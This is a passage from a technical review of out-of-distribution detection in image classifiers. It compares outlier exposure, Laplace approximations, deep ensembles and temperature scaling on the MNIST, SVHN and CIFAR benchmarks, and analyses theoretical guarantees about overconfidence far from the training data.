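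When real outliers are available, training on them still works better than at least one recent method that generates synthetic outliers. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* reports a lower FPR95 for plain outlier exposure than for ATOL, which uses synthetic outliers: 4.0% versus 12.9% on CIFAR-10, and 47.0% versus 64.7% on CIFAR-100.

Adding artificial outliers to real ones looks more promising, and the artificial ones can be very crude. Ma and colleagues cut images into blocks, each 1/64 of the picture, and rearrange them until no object is recognisable. Adding these scrambled images to the real outliers lowered FPR95 from 47.6% to 32.5% for a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with a relative of outlier exposure. Images from a trained generator did only slightly better, at 30.8%. Scrambled images probably help because they keep the colours and textures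 of their source, so the network can't reject them on style alone.

### Better use of the same outliers

Other recent work keeps real outliers and changes how the network learns from them. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared many of these variants. The outliers are Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-10 and a larger version of ImageNet for the standard 1,000 classes. FPR95, with in-distribution images as the positives, is an average over five and four test sets respectively:

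| Method | Use of outliers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | none | 52.2% | 75.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | none; measures distances between features | 19.6% | 49.5% |
| Outlier exposure | uniform target | 13.8% | 61.9% |
| POEM | selects outliers near the boundary | 17.8% | 67.8% |
| MixOE | blends outliers with task images | 13.6% | 70.1% |
| DivOE | alters outliers to make them more informative | 11.7% | 60.1% |
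| RecOE | fits separate feature subspaces | 4.4% | 36.3% |

Selecting or altering the outliers changes little, and on ImageNet two of the three methods that do so perform worse than the 2018 method. Mahalanobis++, which uses no outliers, also beats the 2018 method there. Part of the gain over plain confidence on ImageNet may come from further training, since the network with outlier exposure classifies 75.9% of images correctly, compared with 68.7% for the network without fine-tuning.

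RecOE, Shen and colleagues' own method, clearly outperforms the others. During fine-tuning, it uses features from the network's second-to-last layer to learn two low-dimensional subspaces, one that reproduces the features of task images well and one that does the same for outliers, while pushing the two subspaces apart. The score for a test image is its reconstruction error in the outlier subspace minus its error in the task subspace. RecOE's lead shrinks when image style doesn't help distinguish outliers from task images. With 100 ImageNet classes as the task and 800 others as outliers, its FPR95 is 63.6%, compared with 69.2% for outlier exposure, but its AUROC is five points lower.

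Wan and colleagues change the target instead. A uniform label treats a school bus as equally similar to a cat and a truck, which they argue discards useful information. Their method, AOE, replaces it with the network's own prediction, softened by dividing the logits by a learned temperature. At a temperature of 4.5, the outlier from the worked example would get a target of 23% for "ship" and 8.5% for each other class. FPR95 under the OpenOOD protocol falls modestly in most cases:

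| Trained on | Near, uniform target | Near, AOE | Far, uniform target | Far, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 30.1% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

The one large gain, on CIFAR-100's far sets, is weaker evidence for the explanation than it looks. Wan and colleagues also gave the outliers random labels, which preserve no similarity between buses and trucks. Random hard labels gave 51.2% and random soft labels 50.2%, so random labels produced roughly half of the improvement. Results on these sets also vary by two to four points between runs.

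### What it costs

Training has to process the outliers as well as the task images. Kristiadi and colleagues compare the extra work to doubling the batch size. Bitterwolf and colleagues follow the schedule from the original experiments, which uses two outliers for every task image and so triples the batch size. Training is still fast on small images. Shen and colleagues measured 14 seconds per epoch for outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, so ten epochs of fine-tuning take under two and a half minutes. RecOE takes about 17 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10 and 73 minutes per epoch on ImageNet, where four epochs take almost five hours. Freezing the network and learning only the two subspaces cuts the ImageNet time to seven and a half minutes per epoch but raises FPR95 from 36.3% to 46.8%.

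Outlier exposure produces a single network of the original size, so prediction takes the same amount of compute as before. Prediction requires one forward pass per image and no access to the outliers.

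## Does confidence fall far away from the training data?

Much of the theory behind Laplace approximations concerns inputs that are far from every training image. A computer stores an image as a list of pixel values, and multiplying every value by a growing factor δ moves the image in a straight line away from the data. The images in the benchmarks' far OOD sets are not far in this sense, because they have ordinary pixel values. Ideally, a classifier's confidence would fall towards 1/c as δ grows, where c is the number of classes, but an ordinary network's confidence rises.

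### Why an ordinary network becomes certain

Many image classifiers are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input to such a network, confidence approaches 100% as the input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers.

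For a given input, each hidden unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its logits are linear functions of the pixels, plus constants. The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a linear region. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a ray from the origin can't return to a region it has left. Since the network has finitely many units, it has finitely many regions, and the ray eventually stays in one of them.

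In that last region, the logit of class k is

z_k = a_k δ + b_k

and the class with the largest slope a_k pulls ahead of the others. With two classes, slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and no constants, the gap between the logits is 0.2δ. Confidence is then 55% at δ = 1, 88% at δ = 10 and over 99.99% at δ = 50. "Almost any" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope. The theorem also assumes that no two classes have identical weights on every pixel within a region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this.

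The result covers convolutional and residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling, but not attention layers, which are not piecewise linear. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides all logits by one constant, doesn't help, because the gap still grows without limit. Hein and colleagues show that confidence does fall in a radial basis function network. Its logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training points, so far away all logits approach zero and confidence approaches 1/c.

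### The Bayesian reply

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi and colleagues analyse binary classifiers with a Gaussian over the weights. Each classifier's single logit has mean m and variance v, and the probit formula divides m by √(1 + (π/8)v).

Take the last-layer version. In the final linear region, the features grow in proportion to δ, so for large δ they are close to δu for some fixed vector u. The mean and variance of the logit are then

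m ≈ δ w*ᵀu and v ≈ δ² uᵀΣu

The standard deviation is the square root of v, so it grows in proportion to δ, just as the mean does. In the rescaled logit, δ cancels:

|m| / √(1 + (π/8)v) → |w*ᵀu| / √((π/8) uᵀΣu)

Suppose the logit is Gaussian with mean δ and standard deviation 2δ. About 69% of the distribution lies above zero, whether δ is 10 or 1,000. At δ = 1,000, nearly every plausible setting of the weights gives one class a probability close to 1, but for about 31% of the settings it is the other class, so the average predicted probability stays near 69%.

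The limit depends on u, and therefore on the image. To get a bound that holds for every image, Kristiadi and colleagues use two inequalities. The product |w*ᵀu| is at most ‖w*‖‖u‖, and uᵀΣu is at least λ_min‖u‖², where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction that the data determine best. The length of u cancels, leaving

confidence far away ≤ σ( ‖w*‖ / √((π/8) λ_min) )

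If the mean weights have norm 1 and λ_min is 4, the denominator is √(1.571) = 1.253, the ratio is 0.798, and so confidence is at most 0.69. A similar bound holds for a Gaussian over all the weights, with an extra factor in the denominator that measures how strongly the slopes in the final region respond to changes in the weights.

The theorem puts an upper limit on confidence but doesn't show that confidence falls. In a network without bias terms (the constants that each layer adds), scaling the image scales every feature by the same factor, and the rescaled logit then increases with δ. In the example, confidence rises from 65% at δ = 1 to 69%. Real networks have bias terms, so confidence can fall as δ grows, and it does in most of Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments.

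The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For a Laplace approximation, λ_min can't exceed 1/h however large the prior variance is, where h is the largest curvature the data contribute in any direction. If h is 100 and the weights have norm 1, the bound is σ(16), which is practically 100%. The actual limit is often lower, since the bound is for the worst case, where the features grow in the direction that the data determine best and that direction is perfectly aligned with the weights.

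### Getting down to one half

Even a tight limit normally stays above 50%, because the mean and the standard deviation grow at the same rate. The limit would reach 50% only if the variance grew faster than δ². *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) attributes the variance's slow growth to the finite number of ReLU features in a network.

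Consider a single input x and a row of ReLU features that switch on at different points t. Past its own point, each feature contributes x − t. Beyond the last of these points no new features join in, so the variance grows only as the square of x. If the features continue along the line forever, every further step brings in new ones. With an independent Gaussian weight on each feature, the variance at x is proportional to

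∫₀ˣ (x − t)² dt = x³/3

The extension adds a random function with mean zero and this cubic variance to each logit. This leaves the logit's mean unchanged, and the added variance is negligible near the origin, where the data lie after centring and scaling. Far away, the rescaled logit shrinks like δ/δ^1.5 = 1/√δ, so confidence tends to 50% with two classes. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that with c classes it tends to exactly 1/c.

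For a logit with mean δ and variance 4δ², and an added variance of 0.1δ³, the confidences are:

| δ | MAP network | Laplace | Laplace with cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 65% | 65% |
| 10 | 100% | 69% | 67% |
| 100 | 100% | 69% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 69% | 51% |

To test the theorem, they scaled 1,000 test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100. Under last-layer Laplace, confidence never quite reached 1/c, and on MNIST it stayed far above that value. The extension brought confidence down to 1/c at a fairly small δ and changed it little at δ = 1.

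Cubic variance in the pixels alone barely affects ordinary images. The full method therefore also adds it to the features in the hidden layers, where an image can lie far from the training data even if its pixel values are unremarkable. With the size of the added variance tuned by validation likelihood, FPR95 averaged over five ordinary OOD sets was:

| Trained on | MAP network | Last-layer Laplace | With the extension |
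|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2% | 24.8% | 3.9% |
| SVHN | 17.8% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 29.8% | 29.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 69.5% | 65.8% |

Tuning on smooth noise as well lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 24.2% but slightly worsened calibration. The same guarantee holds in all four rows, yet the extension lowers FPR95 by 21 points on MNIST and by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, so a proof about the limit evidently gives little indication of how much a method will help with ordinary images.

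### Noise multiplied by 2,000

*Being Bayesian* contains the most direct test of behaviour far from the data. Kristiadi and colleagues generated 2,000 images of uniform noise, multiplied every pixel by 2,000 and used the results as an OOD set. These are the AUROCs, with two ordinary OOD sets for comparison:

| Trained on | OOD images | MAP network | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer, diagonal | All-layer, Kronecker |
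|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 0.1% | 9.6% | 53.7% | 97.3% |
| SVHN | Scaled noise | 11.9% | 99.6% | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 10.9% | 100.0% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise | 2.8% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.8% | 96.4% | 95.5% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 91.9% | 92.7% | 92.8% | 92.2% |

The MAP network is much worse than guessing at detecting scaled noise, because it is more confident about the noise than about most real images. On CIFAR-10, its average confidence on the noise is 98.7%. Last-layer Laplace lowers that to 17.4%, not far above the 10% minimum for ten classes.

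Last-layer Laplace fails on MNIST, where its average confidence on the noise is 99.9%. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the eigenvalues of the covariance may be too small, perhaps because of the architecture and the training procedure. If so, the bound on confidence still holds, but it is so loose that it is close to 100%. The all-layer Kronecker version avoids the problem on MNIST but does worse than last-layer Laplace on the other three training sets.

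The theorem covers only two classes, but these networks have ten or a hundred. Kristiadi and colleagues also ran a two-class version. They used the two classes in each data set that a network most often confuses, and scaled the noise by 100. Last-layer Laplace then had AUROCs between 93.6% and 99.8%, and it succeeded on MNIST too (99.6%). But it also made the model less confident on familiar images. For the two CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence on test images fell from 96.3% to 76.4%.

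The bottom two rows of the table are a better guide to everyday use. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace raises AUROC by 89 points on scaled noise but by 0.6 points on house numbers. The all-layer Kronecker version raises it by 77 points on scaled noise and lowers it by one point on house numbers.

### Real pixels are bounded

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The all-white image is the farthest possible from the all-black image at the origin. Uniform noise reaches that distance when multiplied by √3, or about 1.7. Multiplied by 2,000, it is more than a thousand times as far away as any real image can be. A one-line check that every pixel is between 0 and 1 would catch all the scaled noise without a neural network.

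Overconfidence starts much closer to the training data. Hein and colleagues scaled uniform noise until an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence, and the median factor was only 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. When they clipped scaled noise back to the legal pixel range, at least 98.7% of the images on each of the four data sets still got a confidence above 95%. A factor of 8.1 pushes about 88% of the pixel values over the maximum, so the clipped image is mostly white. Ordinary networks are therefore overconfident on legal inputs too, but the Bayesian theorem describes a limit that those inputs may be very far from.

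A harsher test in *Being Bayesian* suggests that the theorem gives little protection when pixels stay within the legal range. Kristiadi and colleagues started from uniform noise and changed each pixel by up to 0.3, within that range, to maximize the MAP network's confidence. On CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace had an average confidence of 99.7% on these images and an AUROC of 9.1%, although it had separated the scaled noise perfectly. A search against the Laplace model itself could find images on which it does even worse. Across all four training sets, the best AUROC of any Laplace version was 69.2%, for the Kronecker version on MNIST.

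Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge in *Being a Bit Frequentist* (2022) that nobody has shown such a guarantee for outliers relatively close to the data, and that Bayesian networks often do poorly on them. The guarantee is more useful for inputs without a fixed range, such as tables of medical measurements, where a value entered in the wrong unit could be a thousand times too large.

### What ensembles and outlier exposure guarantee

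Far from the training data, a deep ensemble of ReLU networks can approach 100% confidence. Each member's probability for one class approaches 100%, so the ensemble's confidence approaches the share of members that predict the most common class. If three of five members predict "ship" and two predict "deer", confidence approaches 60%. If all five predict "ship", it approaches 100%, and nothing in the training prevents that. The Laplace approximation also averages predictions, but over a Gaussian distribution of weights that always includes some favouring the other class, so its confidence levels off below 100%.

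In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) study a related case in which a single input feature grows while the others stay fixed. They prove that, under mild conditions, the uncertainty of a ReLU classifier levels off at a fixed value. This also holds for ensembles, and for scores such as entropy and the disagreement between members. A detector can still work well if its uncertainty levels off at a high enough value, as last-layer Laplace does for scaled noise on CIFAR-10, so their conclusion that these methods can't reliably detect OOD inputs goes a little too far. For an ensemble, though, the value depends on what a handful of members happen to predict.

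Fitting a Laplace approximation to each ensemble member restores a limit on confidence far from the training data. Eschenhagen and colleagues extend the earlier analysis to more than two classes and show that a mixture of Laplace approximations avoids full certainty there. An ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average, so limits on the members' confidence also limit the ensemble's.

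Outlier exposure changes the weights of a ReLU network but leaves its architecture alone, so Hein and colleagues' theorem still applies. In a two-dimensional example, Kristiadi and colleagues drew the training outliers from a square around the data. The network had low confidence around the data, as intended, but became overconfident again further out. The image experiments in *Being Bayesian* show the same pattern, and also what happens when a last-layer Laplace approximation is added to a network trained with outliers. For CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were:

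| OOD images | Outlier exposure | Outlier exposure with last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Noise scaled by 2,000 | 6.5% | 93.6% |
| Legal noise adjusted for high confidence | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The combination keeps the strong result on house numbers and fixes most of the failure on scaled noise. On CIFAR-100 it fixes the failure only partly, raising AUROC on scaled noise from 1.3% to 64.5%. Neither method helps with the adjusted noise on CIFAR-10.

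Hein and colleagues' training method, ACET, targets that last case. It closely resembles outlier exposure, with smoothed noise as the outliers. ACET searches near each noise image for the image that the network classifies with the highest confidence, then trains the network to give that image low confidence. On CIFAR-10, this raised AUROC on adjusted noise from 3.5% to 99.9%. The theorem still applied, and the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 but stayed finite. AUROC against SVHN improved from 85.0% to 98.1%, but it stayed at about 85% against CIFAR-100, whose images look most like the training set.

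## Which method detects best on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR?

On images with ordinary pixel values, outlier exposure usually detects best. Deep ensembles come second, and a plain Laplace approximation does about as well as the MAP network it starts from. This order comes from three studies that compare the methods on the same networks: *Learnable Uncertainty* and *Being a Bit Frequentist*, both by Kristiadi and colleagues, and *Laplace Redux* by Daxberger and colleagues. The order does not hold for every pair of data sets, and some of the biggest gaps in the published averages come from a single data set of random pixels.

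### Three different Laplace approximations

All three studies train the same network on CIFAR-10, WideResNet-16-4, which has 16 layers and four times the standard width. All three use ensembles of five. Their tables also share the label "LA", but it stands for a different Laplace approximation in each study:

| | *Learnable Uncertainty* | *Being a Bit Frequentist* | *Laplace Redux* |
|---|---|---|---|
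| Layers covered | last | all | last |
| Form of the curvature | Kronecker | diagonal | Kronecker |
| Prior variance | from weight decay, untuned | tuned on held-out familiar images | tuned by marginal likelihood |
| Network for MNIST | WideResNet | LeNet (five layers) | LeNet |
| Outlier exposure | with last-layer Laplace on top | plain | not tested |
| Noise among the OOD sets | yes | yes | no |

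The all-layer diagonal version of the Laplace approximation is the weakest, since it ignores correlations between weights and predicts by sampling all of them. Kristiadi and colleagues chose it to show that training with outlier images helps even a crude approximation. Its scores are therefore poor evidence about the last-layer versions that Daxberger and colleagues recommend.

Adding a Laplace approximation to outlier exposure matters less. In *Being Bayesian*, it changed the AUROC on SVHN by only 0.1 points, so the combined result is still a fair estimate of how well outlier exposure alone works on ordinary images.

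### The averages depend heavily on uniform noise

*Being a Bit Frequentist* has the widest comparison. Its average FPR95 values are:

| Trained on | MAP network | Laplace (all layers, diagonal) | Deep ensemble | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.7% | 19.4% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69.4% | 68.7% | 61.4% | 16.2% |
| SVHN | 22.4% | 17.1% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 53.6% | 32.3% | 22.8% |
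| CIFAR-100 | 81.0% | 81.3% | 73.3% | 54.0% |

Outlier exposure has the lowest average in every row, and the ensemble has the second lowest. Laplace is within two points of the MAP network except on SVHN, where it is five points better.

Each average covers six OOD sets, or five for CIFAR-100, and one of them is uniform noise. Leaving that set out changes the CIFAR results a good deal:

| Trained on | MAP network | Laplace | Deep ensemble | Outlier exposure |
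|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.3% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 27.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.8% | 76.9% | 68.1% | 67.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's lead over the MAP network shrinks from 20 points to 6.5. On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure's lead over the ensemble shrinks from 19 points to 0.6. The ensemble accepts 94.3% of the noise images on CIFAR-100 and outlier exposure accepts none, which accounts for almost all of the gap between their averages.

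Uniform noise has so much influence because its images seem to get nearly the same confidence, so they tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. The whole set then works almost like a single test image, although it makes up a sixth of the average. The MAP network trained on CIFAR-10 accepts 87.7% of the noise images, yet its AUROC on them is 93.0%. Suppose 95% of familiar images score above 60%, and 92% of them score above 84%. If every noise image scores between 80% and 84%, the detector accepts all of them and FPR95 is 100%, although AUROC is at least 92%. If a different training run puts the noise at 40%, FPR95 drops to zero.

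The two studies by Kristiadi and colleagues show how far this can swing. For the ensembles, FPR95 was:

| Trained on | OOD sets | *Learnable Uncertainty* | *Being a Bit Frequentist* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of the other five | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 15.7% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of the other four shared sets | 69.5% | 68.1% |

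The ensemble's published average for CIFAR-10 is 47.6% in one study and 32.3% in the other. The 15-point difference comes entirely from the noise data, since results on the other five sets differ by less than two points and in the opposite direction.

In *Learnable Uncertainty*, the CIFAR-10 ensemble has an average confidence of 89% on the noise, about the same as a single network, so its members must nearly always have agreed on the label. In *Being a Bit Frequentist*, the ensemble averages 41%, against 82% for a single network, which suggests that its members picked different labels. When each network gives nearly the same output for every noise image, the ensemble's confidence depends on just five predictions, and whether they agree is largely chance.

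### The error bars leave out training

The published error bars do not reflect this. *Being a Bit Frequentist* reports an error of 0.0 for every FPR95 value of the MAP network, the ensemble and outlier exposure. It averages results over five prediction runs that use the same trained networks and vary only the random draws of weights. These three methods draw no weights, so their results are identical in every run. The zero errors therefore do not show how a newly trained network would perform.

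*Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found that networks differing only in their random seed varied widely in how well they detected out-of-distribution images. It attributes this to training, which brings every network to a low loss on in-distribution images but doesn't constrain the loss on other images.

The errors in *Laplace Redux* apparently include variation between training runs, because they are above zero even for the MAP network. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the test set, the MAP network has an AUROC of 91.8% with an error of 1.2 points, and the ensemble of five networks has 95.4% with an error of 0.2. Averaging five networks therefore seems to protect against an unlucky training run as well as improve the typical result. Because single networks vary this much, a one-point difference between two of them, each trained once, is weak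 evidence that one method is better.

### Pair by pair

*Being a Bit Frequentist* reports 29 pairs of training set and OOD set. Outlier exposure has the lowest FPR95 of the four methods on 22 of them and ties for the lowest on three. The ensemble wins the other four, and it does worse than the MAP network on only one pair, Fashion-MNIST against uniform noise. These ten pairs show the range:

| Trained on | OOD images | MAP network | Laplace | Deep ensemble | Outlier exposure |
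|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 87.7% | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 73.5% | 72.2% | 65.8% | 38.5% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 18.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| SVHN | Smooth noise | 17.3% | 10.1% | 6.9% | 12.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 34.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 53.3% | 53.8% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 61.2% | 61.4% | 52.5% | 57.8% |
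| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.8% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 82.0% | 82.8% | 75.3% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smooth noise | 79.5% | 79.2% | 58.7% | 65.2% |

Outlier exposure does best when a classifier of digits or clothes is tested on photographs, as expected, since its training outliers were downscaled ImageNet photographs. It also nearly halves FPR95 when a clothes classifier is tested on handwritten digits, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs.

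The ensemble detects best when the network is trained on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and tested against the other. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, outlier exposure does slightly worse than the plain MAP network. Hendrycks and colleagues also saw almost no gain from outlier exposure on that pair, so the choice of outliers is probably not the only cause. Even the ensemble detects poorly. It accepts half of the CIFAR-100 images as in-distribution when trained on CIFAR-10, and three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images when trained on CIFAR-100.

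The ensemble's other two wins are on smooth noise, for the classifiers trained on SVHN and CIFAR-100. For the SVHN classifier, smooth noise is the only OOD set from which outlier exposure accepts more than 0.2% of the images.

#### Do the other studies agree?

Three OOD sets for CIFAR-10 appear in all three studies, which makes it possible to check the order on networks trained separately. The AUROCs are:

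| OOD images | Study | MAP network | Laplace | Deep ensemble | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | *Learnable Uncertainty* | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| SVHN | *Being a Bit Frequentist* | 95.6% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 98.2% |
| SVHN | *Laplace Redux* | 91.8% | 92.0% | 95.4% | – |
| LSUN scenes | *Learnable Uncertainty* | 92.5% | 92.5% | 93.7% | 94.9% |
| LSUN scenes | *Being a Bit Frequentist* | 91.8% | 92.0% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
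| LSUN scenes | *Laplace Redux* | 94.5% | 94.6% | 95.3% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | *Learnable Uncertainty* | 90.0% | 90.1% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | *Being a Bit Frequentist* | 89.8% | 89.9% | 91.3% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | *Laplace Redux* | 90.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | – |

On CIFAR-100, the ensemble consistently beats the MAP network by 1.1 to 1.5 points, and outlier exposure beats it by at most 0.3. On SVHN, the ensemble's advantage ranges from 0 to 3.6 points, mostly because the MAP networks differ so much. Laplace stays within 0.3 points of the MAP network in every row, whichever version of Laplace the study used.

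Eschenhagen and colleagues gained 1.9 points on SVHN using a deliberately wide prior variance, so some of the small gains here may reflect cautious tuning. Kristiadi and colleagues got much better detection on CIFAR-10 when they tuned the prior variance on outlier images, but that result doesn't belong in a comparison of plain methods.

Outlier exposure is less clearly the best choice for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. In *Learnable Uncertainty*, its average FPR95 is 59.6%, compared with 59.3% for the ensemble. When uniform noise is excluded, the ensemble does better, with 68.0% against 71.5%. Much of its advantage comes from SVHN, where the FPR95 is 62.1% for the ensemble, 73.8% for the MAP network and 75.9% for outlier exposure. *Being a Bit Frequentist* omits SVHN from its CIFAR-100 detection results, though it lists the average confidence on it. Including SVHN might have made outlier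 exposure look less impressive in those results.

#### A better network can matter more than the method

The results for MNIST differ sharply between the two studies, even though both use the same six kinds of OOD images:

| Network | MAP network | Laplace | Deep ensemble | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 17.7% | 19.4% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| WideResNet | 5.0% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 5.5% |

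An ordinary WideResNet detects out-of-distribution images about as well as a LeNet trained with outliers. The WideResNet gains almost nothing from the other methods, and outlier exposure makes it slightly worse at rejecting handwritten letters (27.5%, compared with 23.9% for the MAP network). The two studies also used different optimisers on MNIST, so the choice of network may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, a method that works very well on a small network may mostly be correcting a weakness that a larger network doesn't have.

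### Lower confidence without better ranking

Papers often list the average confidence on OOD images next to the detection scores and treat a lower value as better. The results in *Laplace Redux* show why a lower value isn't enough. Daxberger and colleagues average over three OOD sets for each training set:

| Method | Confidence, MNIST | AUROC, MNIST | Confidence, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
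| MAP network | 75.0% | 96.5% | 76.1% | 92.1% |
| Last-layer Laplace, default | 67.5% | 96.2% | 69.0% | 92.2% |
| Last-layer Laplace, full empirical Fisher | 56.1% | 96.4% | 55.7% | 92.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 65.7% | 97.5% | 65.4% | 94.0% |
| Variational Bayes | 73.2% | 95.8% | 58.8% | 88.7% |
| SWAG | 75.8% | 96.5% | 68.1% | 91.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the Laplace version with the full empirical Fisher lowers average OOD confidence from 76.1% to 55.7%, but raises AUROC by only 0.3 points, less than the error of 0.5. The ensemble lowers confidence by about half as much but has a clearly higher AUROC. Variational Bayes, which learns the centre and width of a Gaussian over the weights during training, has the second-lowest confidence and the worst AUROC.

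Familiar images can lose confidence too, so detection improves only if OOD images lose more than familiar images that started at a similar level.

Lower confidence helps a user who takes the probability at face value, for example by acting on every prediction above 90%, because fewer OOD images pass that threshold. But if the images' ranking is unchanged, the user could have rejected the same images by raising the threshold on the original network.

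#### Temperature scaling as a control

Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, is a useful comparison because it lowers confidence without any information about which images are unfamiliar. In *Learnable Uncertainty*, it lowers the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on OOD images from 74.2% to 60.5%. Without uniform noise, the average FPR95 values are:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
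|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Last-layer Laplace, untuned | 43.5% | 76.2% |
| MAP network with temperature scaling | 40.0% | 72.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 37.2% | 68.0% |
| Deep ensemble with temperature scaling | 33.9% | 66.9% |

Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single number, improves detection more than this Laplace approximation does. A Laplace approximation should therefore beat temperature scaling, as well as the unscaled MAP network, before we conclude that its variances identify unfamiliar images.

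Temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence when there are ten classes, though not when there are two, because softmax depends on all the logits. For example, a familiar image that could be a cat or a dog might have logits of 4 and 2 for those classes and −6 for the other eight. An OOD image might have a logit of 4 for "ship" and −0.5 for each of the other nine classes. Their confidences are 88% and 91%, so the OOD image wrongly ranks first. Dividing all the logits by 2 gives 70% and 51%, which corrects the order. The OOD image loses more confidence because its remaining probability is spread over many classes, and each of them gains when the logits shrink. If real OOD images often have this pattern, it would explain the improvement.

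Temperature scaling doesn't always help. It hardly changes the average FPR95 of the MAP network trained on SVHN (25.9% before and 25.6% after). With uniform noise included, it seems to make the CIFAR-100 ensemble much worse, raising its average FPR95 from 59.3% to 72.3%. Here, too, most of the noise images crossed the threshold together, and the share that the ensemble accepts rose from 15.7% to 99.5%.

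### Accuracy and calibration on familiar images

A detector also has to classify familiar images well. *Being a Bit Frequentist* gives these results for the two CIFAR sets:

| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MAP network | 94.8% | 96.7% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace | 94.8% | 96.4% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 95.7% | 95.9% | 4.5% |
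| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 94.6% | 96.9% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | MAP network | 76.7% | 84.7% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 76.6% | 81.6% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 80.0% | 80.9% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 76.7% | 85.1% | 15.0% |

The ensemble improves accuracy by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, while Laplace and outlier exposure leave it almost unchanged. On the easier training sets, the ensemble gains 1.2 points on Fashion-MNIST and at most 0.2 on MNIST and SVHN.

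The reported ECE values are too large to have come from the usual formula. On MNIST, for instance, the MAP network has an accuracy of 99.4%, an average confidence of 99.1% and a reported ECE of 6.4%. The usual formula weights bins by size, so ECE can't exceed the error rate plus the average gap between confidence and 100%, which is 0.6% + 0.9% = 1.5%. Perhaps the calculation gave every bin the same weight, regardless of how many images it held.

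The difference between average confidence and accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't involve bins. On CIFAR-100, average confidence exceeds accuracy by 8.0 points for the MAP network, 5.0 for Laplace, 0.9 for the ensemble and 8.4 for outlier exposure. This difference puts the methods in the same order as the reported ECE on both CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, so the ranking seems sound even if the ECE values are not.

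Outlier exposure is the best detector on average but the worst calibrated on familiar images. Its extra loss applies only to the outliers, so the model still trains on familiar images with ordinary cross-entropy loss and remains overconfident on them.

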